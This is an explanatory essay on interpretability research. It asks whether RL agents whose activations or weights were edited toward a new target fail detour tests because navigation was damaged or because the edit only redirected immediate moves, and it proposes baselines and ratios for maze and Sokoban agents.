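# Why edited agents fail detours: damaged navigation or shallow retargeting

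## What a failed detour leaves undecided

Artificial agents that navigate mazes or video games are usually neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned reward. After training, researchers can change numbers inside the network to try to send the agent somewhere new, such as an empty corner instead of the object it learned to seek. If the agent then walks straight to the corner, the researchers appear to have found its goal and replaced it. A harder test is to block the direct route and leave a longer one open. An agent that uses its route-finding to reach the new target should take the longer route.

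When an edited agent fails this trial, the failure alone doesn't show whether the edit damaged the agent's ability to navigate or left that ability intact and redirected only its immediate moves. If the edit damaged navigation, it may still have changed the part of the network that sets the agent's goal, and the failed detour is no evidence that it didn't. If the agent can still navigate but never used that ability to reach the new target, the edit didn't change the goal and instead changed something closer to a reflex.

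Several comparisons can help separate these explanations. No published study seems to have run all of them on one edited agent, so the evidence is scattered across different networks.

### Policies, edits and detour tests

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into its next action. Researchers write it π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. A network computes these probabilities by passing the observation through a series of layers. Each layer produces intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with every observation. The weights are the numbers that determine how one layer's activations turn into the next layer's. They are set during training and stay fixed afterward.

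An activation edit changes a network's activations while it runs. A common form is h′ = h + αv, where h is the list of activations in one layer, v is a direction the researcher believes represents some target, and α is the strength of the edit. The network recomputes its activations at each step, so the researcher normally has to reapply the edit each time.

A weight edit changes an agent's weights and lasts until someone undoes it. The blog post *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes such edits to an agent with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Copies of the agent were trained further, each rewarded for a single task such as killing cows, and the weights that changed most were then transplanted into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to perform as well on the task as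 the retrained copy.

A detour test blocks the direct route to a target but leaves a longer route open. In the maze below, S is the start, O is the original target (what the agent pursued before the edit), N is the new target, X is the blocked corridor and # is a wall.

```
#############
#...........#
#.####.####.#
#O....S..X.N#
#############
```

N is five moves to the right of S when the corridor is open. With the block in place, the shortest route takes nine moves: up two, right five, down two. A block in the mirror-image position on the left would make O as hard to reach as N. Each arrangement of walls, start and objects is a layout.

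### The maze network and the Sokoban network

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to steer a mouse to cheese through randomly generated mazes, always with the cheese in the upper right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner.

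They also trained versions in which the cheese could lie anywhere within a larger top-right region. The version trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares became the standard subject for editing after Mini, Grietzer and colleagues chose it for *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. It has no memory, and its input is a 64×64 colour picture of the whole maze. Because the layers are convolutional, a position in a middle layer corresponds roughly to a position in the maze, so an edit can specify a place. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (grids of activations) that track the cheese. They then set a single activation in one of those channels, out of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5. The mouse often, but not always, went towards the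 corresponding part of the maze.

These mazes contain no loops. Exactly one path joins any two squares, so a block in the corridor would cut the target off. To build a detour, a researcher has to open a wall somewhere else, which produces a kind of maze that the network was never trained on.

The other agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries internal state from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained one with 1.29 million parameters on levels with four boxes, which it sees as 10×10 images with one pixel per tile. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent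 Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network of the same design on an 8×8 symbolic board, so a result for one network may not hold for the other.

Both teams could read the agent's intended route from its activations several moves ahead. Bush and colleagues show an example in which the agent forms an appealing short route for a box, drops it as infeasible and settles on a longer one, which is the behaviour a detour test looks for. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later traced such plans to particular channels and weights. But the edits in this work mostly change the route or the next push, not the puzzle's targets, and according to the Craftax post, retargeting is infeasible in Sokoban. The Sokoban work therefore gives strong evidence about how an agent finds routes and how edits disturb that process, but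 only weak evidence about what happens when an edit specifies a new target.

### Competent and incompetent failure

Langosco and colleagues distinguish between losing an ability and aiming it at the wrong thing, and they credit Evan Hubinger and others with perhaps the first explicit version of this distinction, in 2019. They apply it to an unedited agent in an unfamiliar environment. Such an agent can fail because it does nothing sensible there, which they call a capability generalization failure, or because it keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, a running and jumping game, they could tell the two apart by watching the agent. If it dies or gets stuck, it has failed in capability, but if it runs past the coin to the end of the level, it has pursued the wrong goal.

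The paper also gives a formal test. For the path τ that a policy followed, p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if a goal-directed agent produced it, averaged over the goals the agent might have had, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if a fixed rule with no goal produced it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low but p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked reliably to where the goal used to be was an agent. For a policy that had memorised one path and got stuck when the start moved, the probability was 0.0674. According to the paper, the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so anyone working with the maze network needs comparisons that take less computation.

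Later work clarified the distinction but did not settle how to apply it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, adds the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, points out that fixing one failure can worsen the other. An agent that predicts its surroundings better will make fewer mistakes, but if its goal is wrong, it will also pursue that goal more effectively. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available capabilities towards a given goal, and measures those capabilities separately, on subtasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, warns that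 consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal.

Applying the distinction to edited agents takes some care, because Langosco and colleagues changed only the environment, whereas an edit changes the network and a detour test then changes the environment as well. An agent that takes a few steps towards a new target and stops at the first wall does not fit neatly into either of their categories, because it has not lost its skill and is not applying that skill to the wrong goal.

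### Five explanations

An edit causes capability damage if it leaves the agent unable to find or follow routes to any target. In the small maze, a damaged agent might shuffle back and forth near S, or turn into walls, whichever target the edit specified. Crude edits can cause such damage. In a blog post on the maze network, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers found that adding random numbers about as large as those in one of their working edits made the policy somewhat incoherent. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that overly strong edits to the Sokoban network could cause random actions.

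Shallow retargeting leaves the agent's route-finding skill intact but changes only its immediate moves, so the agent doesn't use that skill to reach the new target. In the small maze, it would walk two squares to the right and stay there, pressed against the block. The Craftax post describes the transplanted weights in roughly this way, as retargetable reflexes without any retargetable long-horizon reasoning, though it calls its evidence inconclusive. Similarly, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), steering a robot policy changed the robot's path and pace, but it still went to the same white mug.

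An edit can also fail because it is too weak to set the target fully. It may act on the right part of the network with too little strength, or change only some of the places where the network holds the target. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues found that low-strength edits failed to produce the intended move. They also suspected that editing a single square made the network malfunction by leaving contradictory information about the other squares. In the maze network, editing all eleven cheese-tracking channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still. To distinguish a weak edit from shallow retargeting, a researcher can increase the edit's strength or coverage, which should eventually make a weak edit work but should do little for one that acts in the wrong place. In practice, though, the edit may cause damage before it is strong enough to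 set the target.

A rival goal is an earlier goal that stays active after the edit and competes with the new target. In that case, the agent in the small maze would turn left and walk to O without hesitating. This is a serious possibility for the maze network, which had at least two goals before anyone edited it. In mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge, Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

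A later project, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found a similar pull in Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order. Even with the locks gone, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding a constant to every activation in one layer switched it to the green key in 94% of runs, but edits to that layer switched it to the red key in at most 52%. The author suspects this is because red always came last in training. At the most extreme settings, the agent also failed more often to collect anything, which may be a sign of capability damage.

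A mouse pursuing a rival goal can also appear to succeed. In the maze above, the open route to N runs through the top-right corner, so a mouse heading only for its old corner would make seven of the nine correct moves. Mirroring the maze left to right removes this coincidence.

Finally, the agent may never have been able to solve the layout, even before it was edited. The maze network trained only on mazes without loops, so it may not be able to handle a maze with one. Arghal and colleagues found that an unedited language model made a steadily smaller share of optimal moves as grid worlds grew larger and their walls denser. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their Sokoban network to larger boards and tested it on long zig-zag corridors. It solved every level up to 15×15 and none from 16×16 upwards, however much extra computation they allowed. In the 2025 study, multiplying the weights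 that extend the network's plans by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40×40 level. The network seems to have had trouble maintaining a plan for a long route, and a detour makes the route longer.

Both explanations can be true at once. A strong edit may set the new target and also damage navigation. A shallow edit leaves route-finding tied to the original target, which can then compete with the new one. Mild damage may go unnoticed in familiar mazes and show only in a layout that the agent could barely solve before the edit. Separate runs of one edited agent may fail for different reasons, so it is probably better to ask how much each cause contributes than to look for a single cause.

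### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the pattern to expect if only one explanation holds. The last column requires a detour of equal difficulty and a restoration edit, which uses the same method to point the agent at its original target. The entries are inferences from the definitions, not measurements.

| Explanation | Direct route to the new target | Detour to the new target | Detour to the original target |
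|---|---|---|---|
| Capability damage | Often fails; may succeed if short and straight | Fails, with aimless or repeated moves | Fails in much the same way |
| Shallow retargeting | Succeeds | Fails, typically at the block | Succeeds, because route-finding still serves this target |
| Edit too weak | Succeeds on some runs, more often as strength rises | Fails more often than the direct route | Succeeds |
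| Rival goal | Succeeds mainly where the rival is distant or lies the same way | Fails, with a competent walk to the rival | Succeeds if the original target is the rival; otherwise the rival may win again |
| Layout the agent could never solve | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

No single column identifies the cause, and a failed detour to the new target appears in every row. Shallow retargeting and a weak edit differ only in how reliable the direct route is, so a researcher who tests one direct route once could easily confuse them. Capability damage and an unsolvable layout are even harder to separate. If the damage is mild enough to spare short, straight routes, their rows are identical, and further tests of the edited agent on the three routes in the table won't distinguish them. To do that, a researcher must run the unedited agent through the same blocked maze with its usual object on square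 N.

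## Whether the unedited agent can take the same detour

That run gives the moved-object baseline, which is the unedited agent's success rate with the object it seeks on the square where the edit would send it. An edited mouse's failure to reach N is evidence about the edit only if the unedited mouse can get round the block to cheese placed there. If the unedited mouse usually succeeds, the network can handle the layout, and any drop in success must come from the edit.

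No published study seems to have made this comparison with a real detour. The closest experiment moved the cheese in mazes that had no second route, and the best evidence of replanning comes from the Sokoban agent. The procedure below is therefore a proposal based on related work.

### Running the comparison

1. Fix the walls, the block and the start square. Decide in advance what counts as reaching N and how many moves the agent gets.
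2. Run the edited agent many times and record where each run ends.
3. Remove the edit, put the object on N, change nothing else, and run the unedited agent equally often.
4. Take the object out of the maze and run the unedited agent again. This gives a base rate, meaning how often the agent reaches N when nothing is there to attract it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the corridor open.

In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would touch an invisible coin and compared their results with that base rate. Tests of the maze network need a similar comparison, because the network's original tendency to head for the top-right corner takes it most of the way to N in the small maze.

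The runs with the corridor open show whether the agent goes to an object on N at all. If an unedited mouse doesn't go to the cheese even when the corridor is open, its failure to reach the cheese when the corridor is blocked doesn't show that it can't find a detour.

The location of the real object while the edited agent runs also matters. If cheese stays on O, the edited mouse has a competing attraction that the unedited mouse, with its only cheese on N, doesn't have. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the maze when they measured their edits, to reduce variance. Running the edited agent both with and without cheese on O takes little extra work and shows how much the real cheese interferes.

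Reaching N also needs a definition, because a run ends when the mouse touches real cheese, but an edited mouse may cross an empty N and keep going. The fairest rule is probably to count the first arrival in both cases and use the base rate to account for accidental crossings.

There are two precedents for the move limit. Arghal and colleagues stopped each run of their language model agent at 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, to filter out runs in which it shuffled back and forth. That limit would allow 13 moves in the small maze, so it would fail a mouse that took the clumsy 19-move detour left past O, round the top of the maze and down to N. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave their maze agents a flat 200 steps in 8×8 mazes. A generous flat limit seems better suited to a detour test, as long as the researcher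 also records the length of the route.

Brown and Young's way of recording results is also worth copying. They trained agents to seek a coloured shape, or one shape and then another, and then put each agent in mazes containing two objects. For every pair of objects, they ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the pairs held back for testing. Agents also remained attracted to features of the first training goal after the second round of training. A maze agent that ends up at the wrong object may therefore be navigating well, so a detour test loses information if it counts "went to O" and "went nowhere" as the same result.

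One hundred runs per condition is a reasonable number. If the true success rate is 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 runs and 14.5 with ten.

### Why success at the original target is weaker evidence

If the unedited agent can get round a block to its object in the usual place, it has some ability to take detours. This doesn't show that it can take the detour the edited agent fails, because the route it took passes different walls and leads to a square that it may be much better at reaching.

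The small maze is symmetrical so that the detours to N and O have the same length. For some agents, this would make success on the left-hand detour decent evidence about the right-hand one. Arghal and colleagues, for example, reflected, rotated and transposed their grids, and swapped the start with the goal, and found that none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure of their agent's behaviour.

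The maze network is different because it was trained with the cheese always in the top right, and the mouse always starts in the bottom left. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with a larger cheese region did better on cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but still used location as a stand-in for cheese until the region was quite large. Two mirror-image detours could therefore take the same number of moves and quite possibly differ in difficulty for this network. An unedited mouse could do well on the detour to N, which leads through the corner that attracts it, and badly on the detour to O, which leads through the opposite corner, so its result on one would not predict its result on the other.

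Putting the object on N avoids the problem, because the edited and unedited agents then have the same walls, start and route, and the same help, if any, from the corner.

### What moving the cheese showed in the maze network

Mini and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2023, but without the detour. For every open square in a maze, they measured how readily the mouse would walk there with the network unedited, with one cheese-tracking channel edited, and with all eleven edited. They also measured this with the network unedited and real cheese placed on the square, which is the moved-object baseline.

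Their measure is the normalized path probability. Take the shortest path from the start s₀ to the target square s_t, with actions a₀, a₁ and so on along the way. Then

P(s_t | π) = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t)

The product in brackets is the probability that the mouse reaches the target without a wasted step. Its t-th root is the geometric mean of the per-step probabilities, so distant squares don't score badly just because they are distant.

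On 13×13 mazes, averaged over all open squares, the score was 0.647 with the single-channel edit and 0.695 with the eleven-channel edit. Real cheese did better than either edit, but Mini and colleagues published that result only as a heatmap without an average, so readers can't calculate from the paper what fraction of the baseline the edits achieved. They had tuned the strength of both edits for the best results, so poorly chosen strengths don't explain the gap. They attribute it to other cheese-seeking circuits in the network that their edits missed. This fits with their finding that editing more channels worked better than editing one channel more strongly.

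The scores can make the mouse seem more likely to complete a route than it is. A constant 0.695 per step over a nine-move route gives about a 4% chance of walking it without a mistake, and 0.647 gives about 2%. The mouse can recover from mistakes, so its chance of eventually arriving may be much higher. The geometric mean can also hide a single step where the mouse usually fails. If a mouse takes the correct action with probability 0.95 at eight of the nine steps and 0.01 at the other, its score is 0.57, which is comparable to the published averages, but it has less than a 1% chance of walking the route directly. Detours tend to have a step like that, where the agent has to turn away from the target. A detour test would be better if it counted arrivals and reported the probability at that step separately.

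Retargeting was also harder in larger mazes and when the target was farther from the path between the start and the top-right corner. The unedited mouse was also less likely to visit squares far from that path, so the edits can explain only part of the difficulty. When Mini and colleagues divided the edited score by the unedited one, the ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, which means the edits helped even where the unedited mouse was unlikely to go. A researcher who saw only the edited scores could easily blame the edits for a weakness the mouse already had.

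None of this tests alternative routes, because the mazes have no loops and the formula assumes only one path to each square. In a maze with loops, a mouse that took a sensible second route would get a low score for leaving the first. The heatmaps therefore show how well an edit can send the mouse down the only available path and, in one condition, how that compares with using cheese.

A later version of the environment may offer a better setting, because an agent trained there would at least have seen mazes with loops before its detour test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a remake of the cheese maze with a fixed size and randomly placed wall blocks. Random blocks can leave several routes open, so the paper defines an optimal policy as one that follows any shortest path. They can also wall off the cheese completely, so a researcher would have to check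 each layout for a route before using it.

### How often the unedited mouse ignores its own cheese

The moved-object baseline is also ambiguous, because an unedited mouse that doesn't reach cheese on N may be unable to get there or may prefer to go somewhere else. The second case is common with the maze network.

Mini and colleagues measured how often the unedited mouse reached the cheese over 5,239 runs, one per maze, with no paths blocked. They kept only mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge, and in which the cheese lay outside the top-right 5×5 squares. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the rest, it usually went to the corner, though in some mazes it went to neither.

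The logistic regression that predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square (where the two paths part) to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those same two points. All three had negative coefficients, so the mouse was less likely to go for cheese that was further away by any of these measures. Dropping the distance to the top-right square lowered accuracy the most, to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others lowered it by less than a percentage point.

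A detour changes the number of steps. Blocking the corridor in the small maze leaves N as far from S in a straight line but lengthens the walk from five moves to nine. Mini and colleagues illustrate the effect with two mazes that have the same straight-line distances but different path lengths to the cheese. The mouse was far less likely to pursue the cheese when the path was longer. This is a selected example, but the regression over thousands of runs found an effect in the same direction. A block could therefore lower the unedited mouse's success by making the cheese less attractive, even if the mouse can still find the route.

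This is why the comparison needs runs with the corridor open and a record of where the mouse ends up when it fails. Suppose the unedited mouse reaches cheese on N in 90% of open mazes and 40% of blocked ones. If most of the failures in blocked mazes end in the top-right corner, the mouse is still navigating, but to the corner instead of the cheese. If most end against the block, the network probably can't find the detour. In both cases the edited agent's success rate should be compared with 40%, but only failures at the block cast doubt on the network's route-finding.

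### Replanning in Sokoban

The Sokoban agent provides much better evidence that an unedited network can find a way round an obstacle. Bush and colleagues built levels by hand in which a box had an obvious route to a marked square, let the agent take a step, and then added a wall across that route. In all five examples they print, the plan they read from the agent's activations changed within the next few steps to a longer route round the new wall.

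These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how many levels the researchers tried or how many the agent went on to solve. They show that the agent can replan this way but not how often it does, and a moved-object baseline would require that rate.

Removing a wall gave less consistent results. In five more hand-built levels, Bush and colleagues opened a shortcut partway through the episode, and the agent switched to it in three and kept its old plan in two. They conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones. Five levels are too few to confirm this, but the difference between adding and removing walls is a reason to design detour tests around new obstacles. An agent that overlooks a shortcut also still finishes the level, so its success rate may not change.

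Bush and colleagues did report counts for their corridor experiment. The agent starts beside a box, with a marked square just beyond it at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto the square looks like progress, but it seals the corridor, which has another box and marked square at its far end. The agent has to push the first box out of the way to reach them. Bush and colleagues tested 80 levels at each of four corridor lengths: 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. (They give the second length as 4 when discussing the results.) They also forced the agent to stand still for zero to five moves at the start, which gave it extra rounds of computation before it acted.

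| Corridor length | Standing moves needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 (or 4) | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The 80 levels at each length are reflections and rotations of a handful of originals, so they amount to far fewer than 80 independent tests. Still, the pattern is regular, and it means that whether the unedited agent can solve a long corridor depends on how long it has to compute first. If a researcher measures the baseline after three standing moves and then runs the edited agent with none, the edit will seem to have destroyed an ability that the unedited agent wouldn't have shown without those moves either. Both agents need the same number of standing moves, and it would be sensible to try several numbers. The maze network doesn't have this problem because it has no memory and would compute the same probabilities however long it stood still.

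Unedited agents can also appear purposeful before they fail. In zig-zag levels that were too large for their network, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent push boxes through some of the lanes and then fail to find the rest of the path. If someone had edited that agent first, the same behaviour would have looked like shallow retargeting, in which the agent starts in the right direction and then stalls.

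### Expressing the result as a ratio

Tom Everitt and colleagues faced a similar problem with language models, which may fail a task through lack of ability or through not using the ability they have. Their solution in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* was to divide actual performance by the performance that the model's abilities would allow, after subtracting what random behaviour would achieve from both:

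GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best] − E[R_random])

E[R_π] is the average return of the agent's policy, E[R_random] is that of a policy that chooses actions at random, and E[R_best] is the highest average return of any policy with the same relevant capabilities. A value of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it does worse than chance. A value above 1 means the researchers misjudged the agent's abilities.

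The researchers estimated the abilities from subtasks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. They separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of one block, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. Models consistently took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task, and most scored below 1.

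An adaptation to detours could use three success rates. Let E be the edited agent's rate of reaching N, M the moved-object baseline, and B the base rate of the unedited agent with no object in the maze. Then

retained share = (E − B) / (M − B)

Suppose the edited agent reaches N in 25% of runs and the base rate is 10%. If the unedited agent reaches cheese on N in 70% of runs, the retained share is 15/60, or 0.25, and the edit falls well short. If the unedited agent manages only 30%, the share is 15/20, or 0.75, and most of the failure was there already. The edited agent did the same thing in both cases. (These figures are invented.)

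Using B instead of random behaviour matters for the maze network because an unedited mouse heading for the top-right corner might fairly often go through it and down to N, while a random walk would rarely do so. Comparing the edited mouse with a random walk could therefore overstate the edit's effect.

The retained share uses a different baseline from Everitt and colleagues' original measure. Their formula compares an agent with others of the same ability, so if an edit wrecked a mouse's navigation, the mouse could still score 1 by doing its best to reach N. The retained share compares the edited mouse with the network before the edit, so the same mouse would score low. A mouse with perfect navigation and a shallow edit would also score low. A low retained share therefore shows that the edit, not the layout, caused the failure, but the other comparisons are needed to divide the loss between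 capability damage and shallow retargeting.

M is also better understood as a lower bound on the network's ability than as an estimate of the best it could do. Everitt and colleagues have to assume that a model uses its ability more fully on a small subtask than on a long task. The corresponding assumption here is that the unedited mouse uses its full ability to reach the cheese, but it plainly doesn't, since it often goes to the corner instead. An edit that attracted the mouse more strongly than real cheese does could therefore produce a share above 1 without any measurement error.

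When M is close to B, the ratio is too noisy to be useful. With M at 15%, B at 10% and 100 runs of each, the denominator is 5 percentage points with a standard error of nearly 5. In that case it is better to report the three rates and say that the layout is too hard to be informative.

### Objections to measuring goal-directedness

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise an earlier definition, which scores an agent by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming it is pursuing some goal. They object to it using a series of odd cases, which are easy to apply to detours because their running example is a mouse looking for cheese.

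In one case, the maze contains no cheese, so no way of wandering is better than another at getting it. In another, the mouse is replaced by a stone, which can't move, so its best behaviour is the same as its random behaviour. In a third, the cheese is replaced by a black hole, and the mouse ends up in it whatever it does. Rajcic and Søgaard worry that a definition can't distinguish pursuing a goal from behaving randomly in cases like these. They concede that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle some of them, including the stone and the black hole, because it accounts for the agent's abilities.

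The retained share works about as well. M and B are both zero, and the ratio is undefined, for a stone, which never reaches N with or without an object there, and for a layout that the unedited agent can never solve. If every route leads to N, M and B are both 100% and the ratio is again undefined. The absence of cheese is not much of a problem, since the edited mouse is always heading for an empty square and the researcher defines success as arriving there. These cases show that M and B have to be published along with the ratio. A top-right target for the maze network can come uncomfortably close to the black hole.

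Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. They ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Similarly, an edit might specify square N, the neighbourhood of N, or just "further right". The layer that Mini and colleagues edited has a 16×16 grid for a 25×25 maze, so each activation covers a patch about one and a half squares across, and the edit couldn't single out one square even if everything else worked. Real cheese on N marks the location more exactly. This mismatch could explain some of the shortfall in the retained share, and counting neighbouring squares as successes would change the result. The best available remedy is to choose the success area before any runs and apply it to both agents. This makes the comparison fair, though it doesn't reveal what the edited mouse is after.

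Rajcic and Søgaard also show that the calculations become intractable when several agents respond to one another, which doesn't affect a lone mouse in a maze. They conclude more broadly that such measures describe how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system itself. They are open to using the measures as practical tools in suitable settings, provided that the assumptions are explicit. The moved-object baseline seems to meet those conditions. It compares how often two versions of a network reach a square, and the comparison would remain valid even if "goal" turned out to be the wrong word for what the edit changed.

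### Layouts that the agent happened to solve

A layout is uninformative if the unedited agent can't solve it, so researchers will want to drop such layouts. Doing this carelessly creates a bias that makes every edit look harmful.

Suppose there are 200 layouts: 100 easy ones that the unedited agent solves 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones that it solves 30% of the time. The researcher runs the agent once on each and keeps the layouts it solved, which will be about 90 easy ones and 30 hard ones. The unedited agent therefore has a perfect record on those 120 layouts, but its true success rate on them is 75%, because it usually fails the 30 hard ones and happened to solve them on that run. The researcher then runs an edited agent whose edit did no harm and set the new target perfectly. It succeeds 75% of the time, so the edit appears to have reduced the success rate by 25 percentage points.

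The remedy is to use the first set of runs only to choose layouts, and then to measure the baseline by running the unedited agent again, as many times as the edited agent. In the example, the new baseline would be about 75%, and the apparent damage would disappear.

Running the agent several times on each layout also helps, because it separates layouts the agent solves reliably from those it solved once. Arghal and colleagues ran their agent ten times on every grid. Mini and colleagues ran theirs once per maze, which is enough for an average over thousands of mazes but would be a poor way to pick individual ones. They discarded many mazes based on where the paths and the cheese lay, not on what the mouse did, so their selection doesn't produce this bias.

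Discarding runs can be as harmful as discarding layouts. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* excluded runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100, and reports that this was rare for the larger models. In a detour test, unfinished runs are those in which the agent stood against the block or wandered in circles, so they have to count as failures.

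Some researchers avoid chance by always taking the network's most probable action. Repeated runs of a layout are then identical, so rerunning the same layouts can't correct the bias, and a subtler version of it remains. An edit might do no systematic harm but still change the outcome in one layout out of ten, turning some failures into successes and some successes into failures. If the researcher kept only solved layouts, there are no failures to reverse, and the edit can only lower the measured success rate. It is better then to choose layouts by their geometry, such as the length of the detour, and keep the ones that the unedited agent failed.

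## Edits that send the agent back to its original target

A mouse can have a low retained share because it has lost its ability to navigate or because the edit was shallow. One way to tell these apart is to test the mouse on a detour to O, which it could reach before the edit. In the small maze, that means opening the right-hand corridor, blocking the left-hand one and seeing whether the mouse gets to O the long way round.

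The researcher also has to choose one of four ways to handle the edit, which would otherwise keep steering the mouse to N.

| Procedure | What a successful detour to O would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the edit off before the run | The unedited agent can take this detour | Says nothing about the edit |
| Restoration edit: write in O by the same method, at the same strength | The editing method can leave detours intact | Unedited parts of the network may do the work |
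| Opposing edit: keep the edit to N and add another that favours O | The agent can navigate while the original edit is running | A failure may come from the two edits conflicting |
| Switch the edit off at the square where the agent got stuck | The agent can recover from that position | Informative mainly if the agent has a memory |

The restoration edit is the most useful of these for detecting capability damage, though a success is easy to overinterpret. No published study seems to have tried one in a blocked maze, so the evidence below comes from related experiments.

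### Switching the edit off

The maze network has no memory, so its action probabilities depend only on its weights and the current picture. An activation edit changes neither, so removing it restores the original network from the next move. If the mouse then walks round the block, this shows only how the unedited mouse behaves. The result would be the same if the edit had turned half the network's activations into noise.

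Switching off the edit where the mouse gets stuck is slightly more useful, because an unedited mouse that starts from S may never visit the square next to the block. If the edited mouse stalls there on its way to N, the researcher can remove the edit, put cheese on N and let the unedited mouse continue from that square. If the unedited mouse also stalls, the network has a weakness at that square, and the edited mouse's stall is poor evidence of shallow retargeting.

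A recurrent network, by contrast, can store the effects of an edit and act on them later. The Sokoban network relies heavily on stored plans. Taufeeque and colleagues measured this in 2025 by setting the stored values of selected channels to zero and recomputing them from the previous observation alone, which erased any plan those channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels that hold its plans cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

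They also showed that changing the stored plan can be enough to decide a route. In one level, a box could reach its target by a path of 13 squares or one of 7. They wrote most of both paths into the network's starting state, leaving each two squares short of complete, and the network took the longer path. When they left the longer path three squares short and the shorter one two, it took the shorter path. They edited only the starting state, so the network was following a trace of an edit that was no longer being applied. One level doesn't show how long such traces usually last. The network also deletes moves from its plan as it carries them out, and it can replan around a new wall, so some traces probably fade quickly.

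For a recurrent agent, it therefore makes sense to switch the edit off at the stuck square in two separate runs. The researcher keeps the network's internal state in one run, and in the other resets it and gives the agent a few moves standing still to plan again. If the agent recovers only after the reset, it was probably following a plan left over from the edit. If it recovers in neither run, it may have pushed a box into a position that makes the level unsolvable, which a Sokoban solver can check.

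Bush and colleagues built 200 levels similar to those in their corridor experiment, and the unedited agent solved none of them without standing moves. They then added vectors that represent stepping into the corridor, pushing the box out of the way, or both, and stopped the edit as soon as the agent had moved the box. With suitable vector strengths, the agent went on to solve levels it otherwise failed. This is the closest Sokoban result to a restoration edit, because the edit served the objective the agent already had. But the agent did the rest of the puzzle with the edit off, so the result doesn't show how well it plans while an edit is running.

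In another of their experiments, they used 200 levels with a short path and a long path to the boxes. They edited the squares along the short path at every step to discourage the agent from using it. They also encouraged the agent to take the long path, but only until it reached that path's first square. When they edited the third layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level 98.8% of the time. It had to complete the whole puzzle with part of the edit still active, which is good evidence that this method, at this strength, doesn't wreck navigation.

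### Reading the result of a restoration edit

In the maze network, a restoration edit that matches the single-channel edit would set one activation in the same channel to +5.5, but at the position corresponding to O instead of N. The comparison also needs the unedited mouse's success on the same left-hand detour, with cheese on O.

In a hypothetical example, the unedited mouse reaches O in 80% of runs, and the mouse with the restoration edit reaches it in 76%. On the right-hand detour, the unedited mouse reaches cheese on N in 70% of runs, but the edited mouse reaches N in 15%. The edit lowers success by 4 percentage points on the left and 55 on the right. General damage to navigation should appear on both sides, so it can't explain most of the failure to reach N. If the edit had instead reduced success at O from 80% to 20%, damaged navigation would be the leading explanation.

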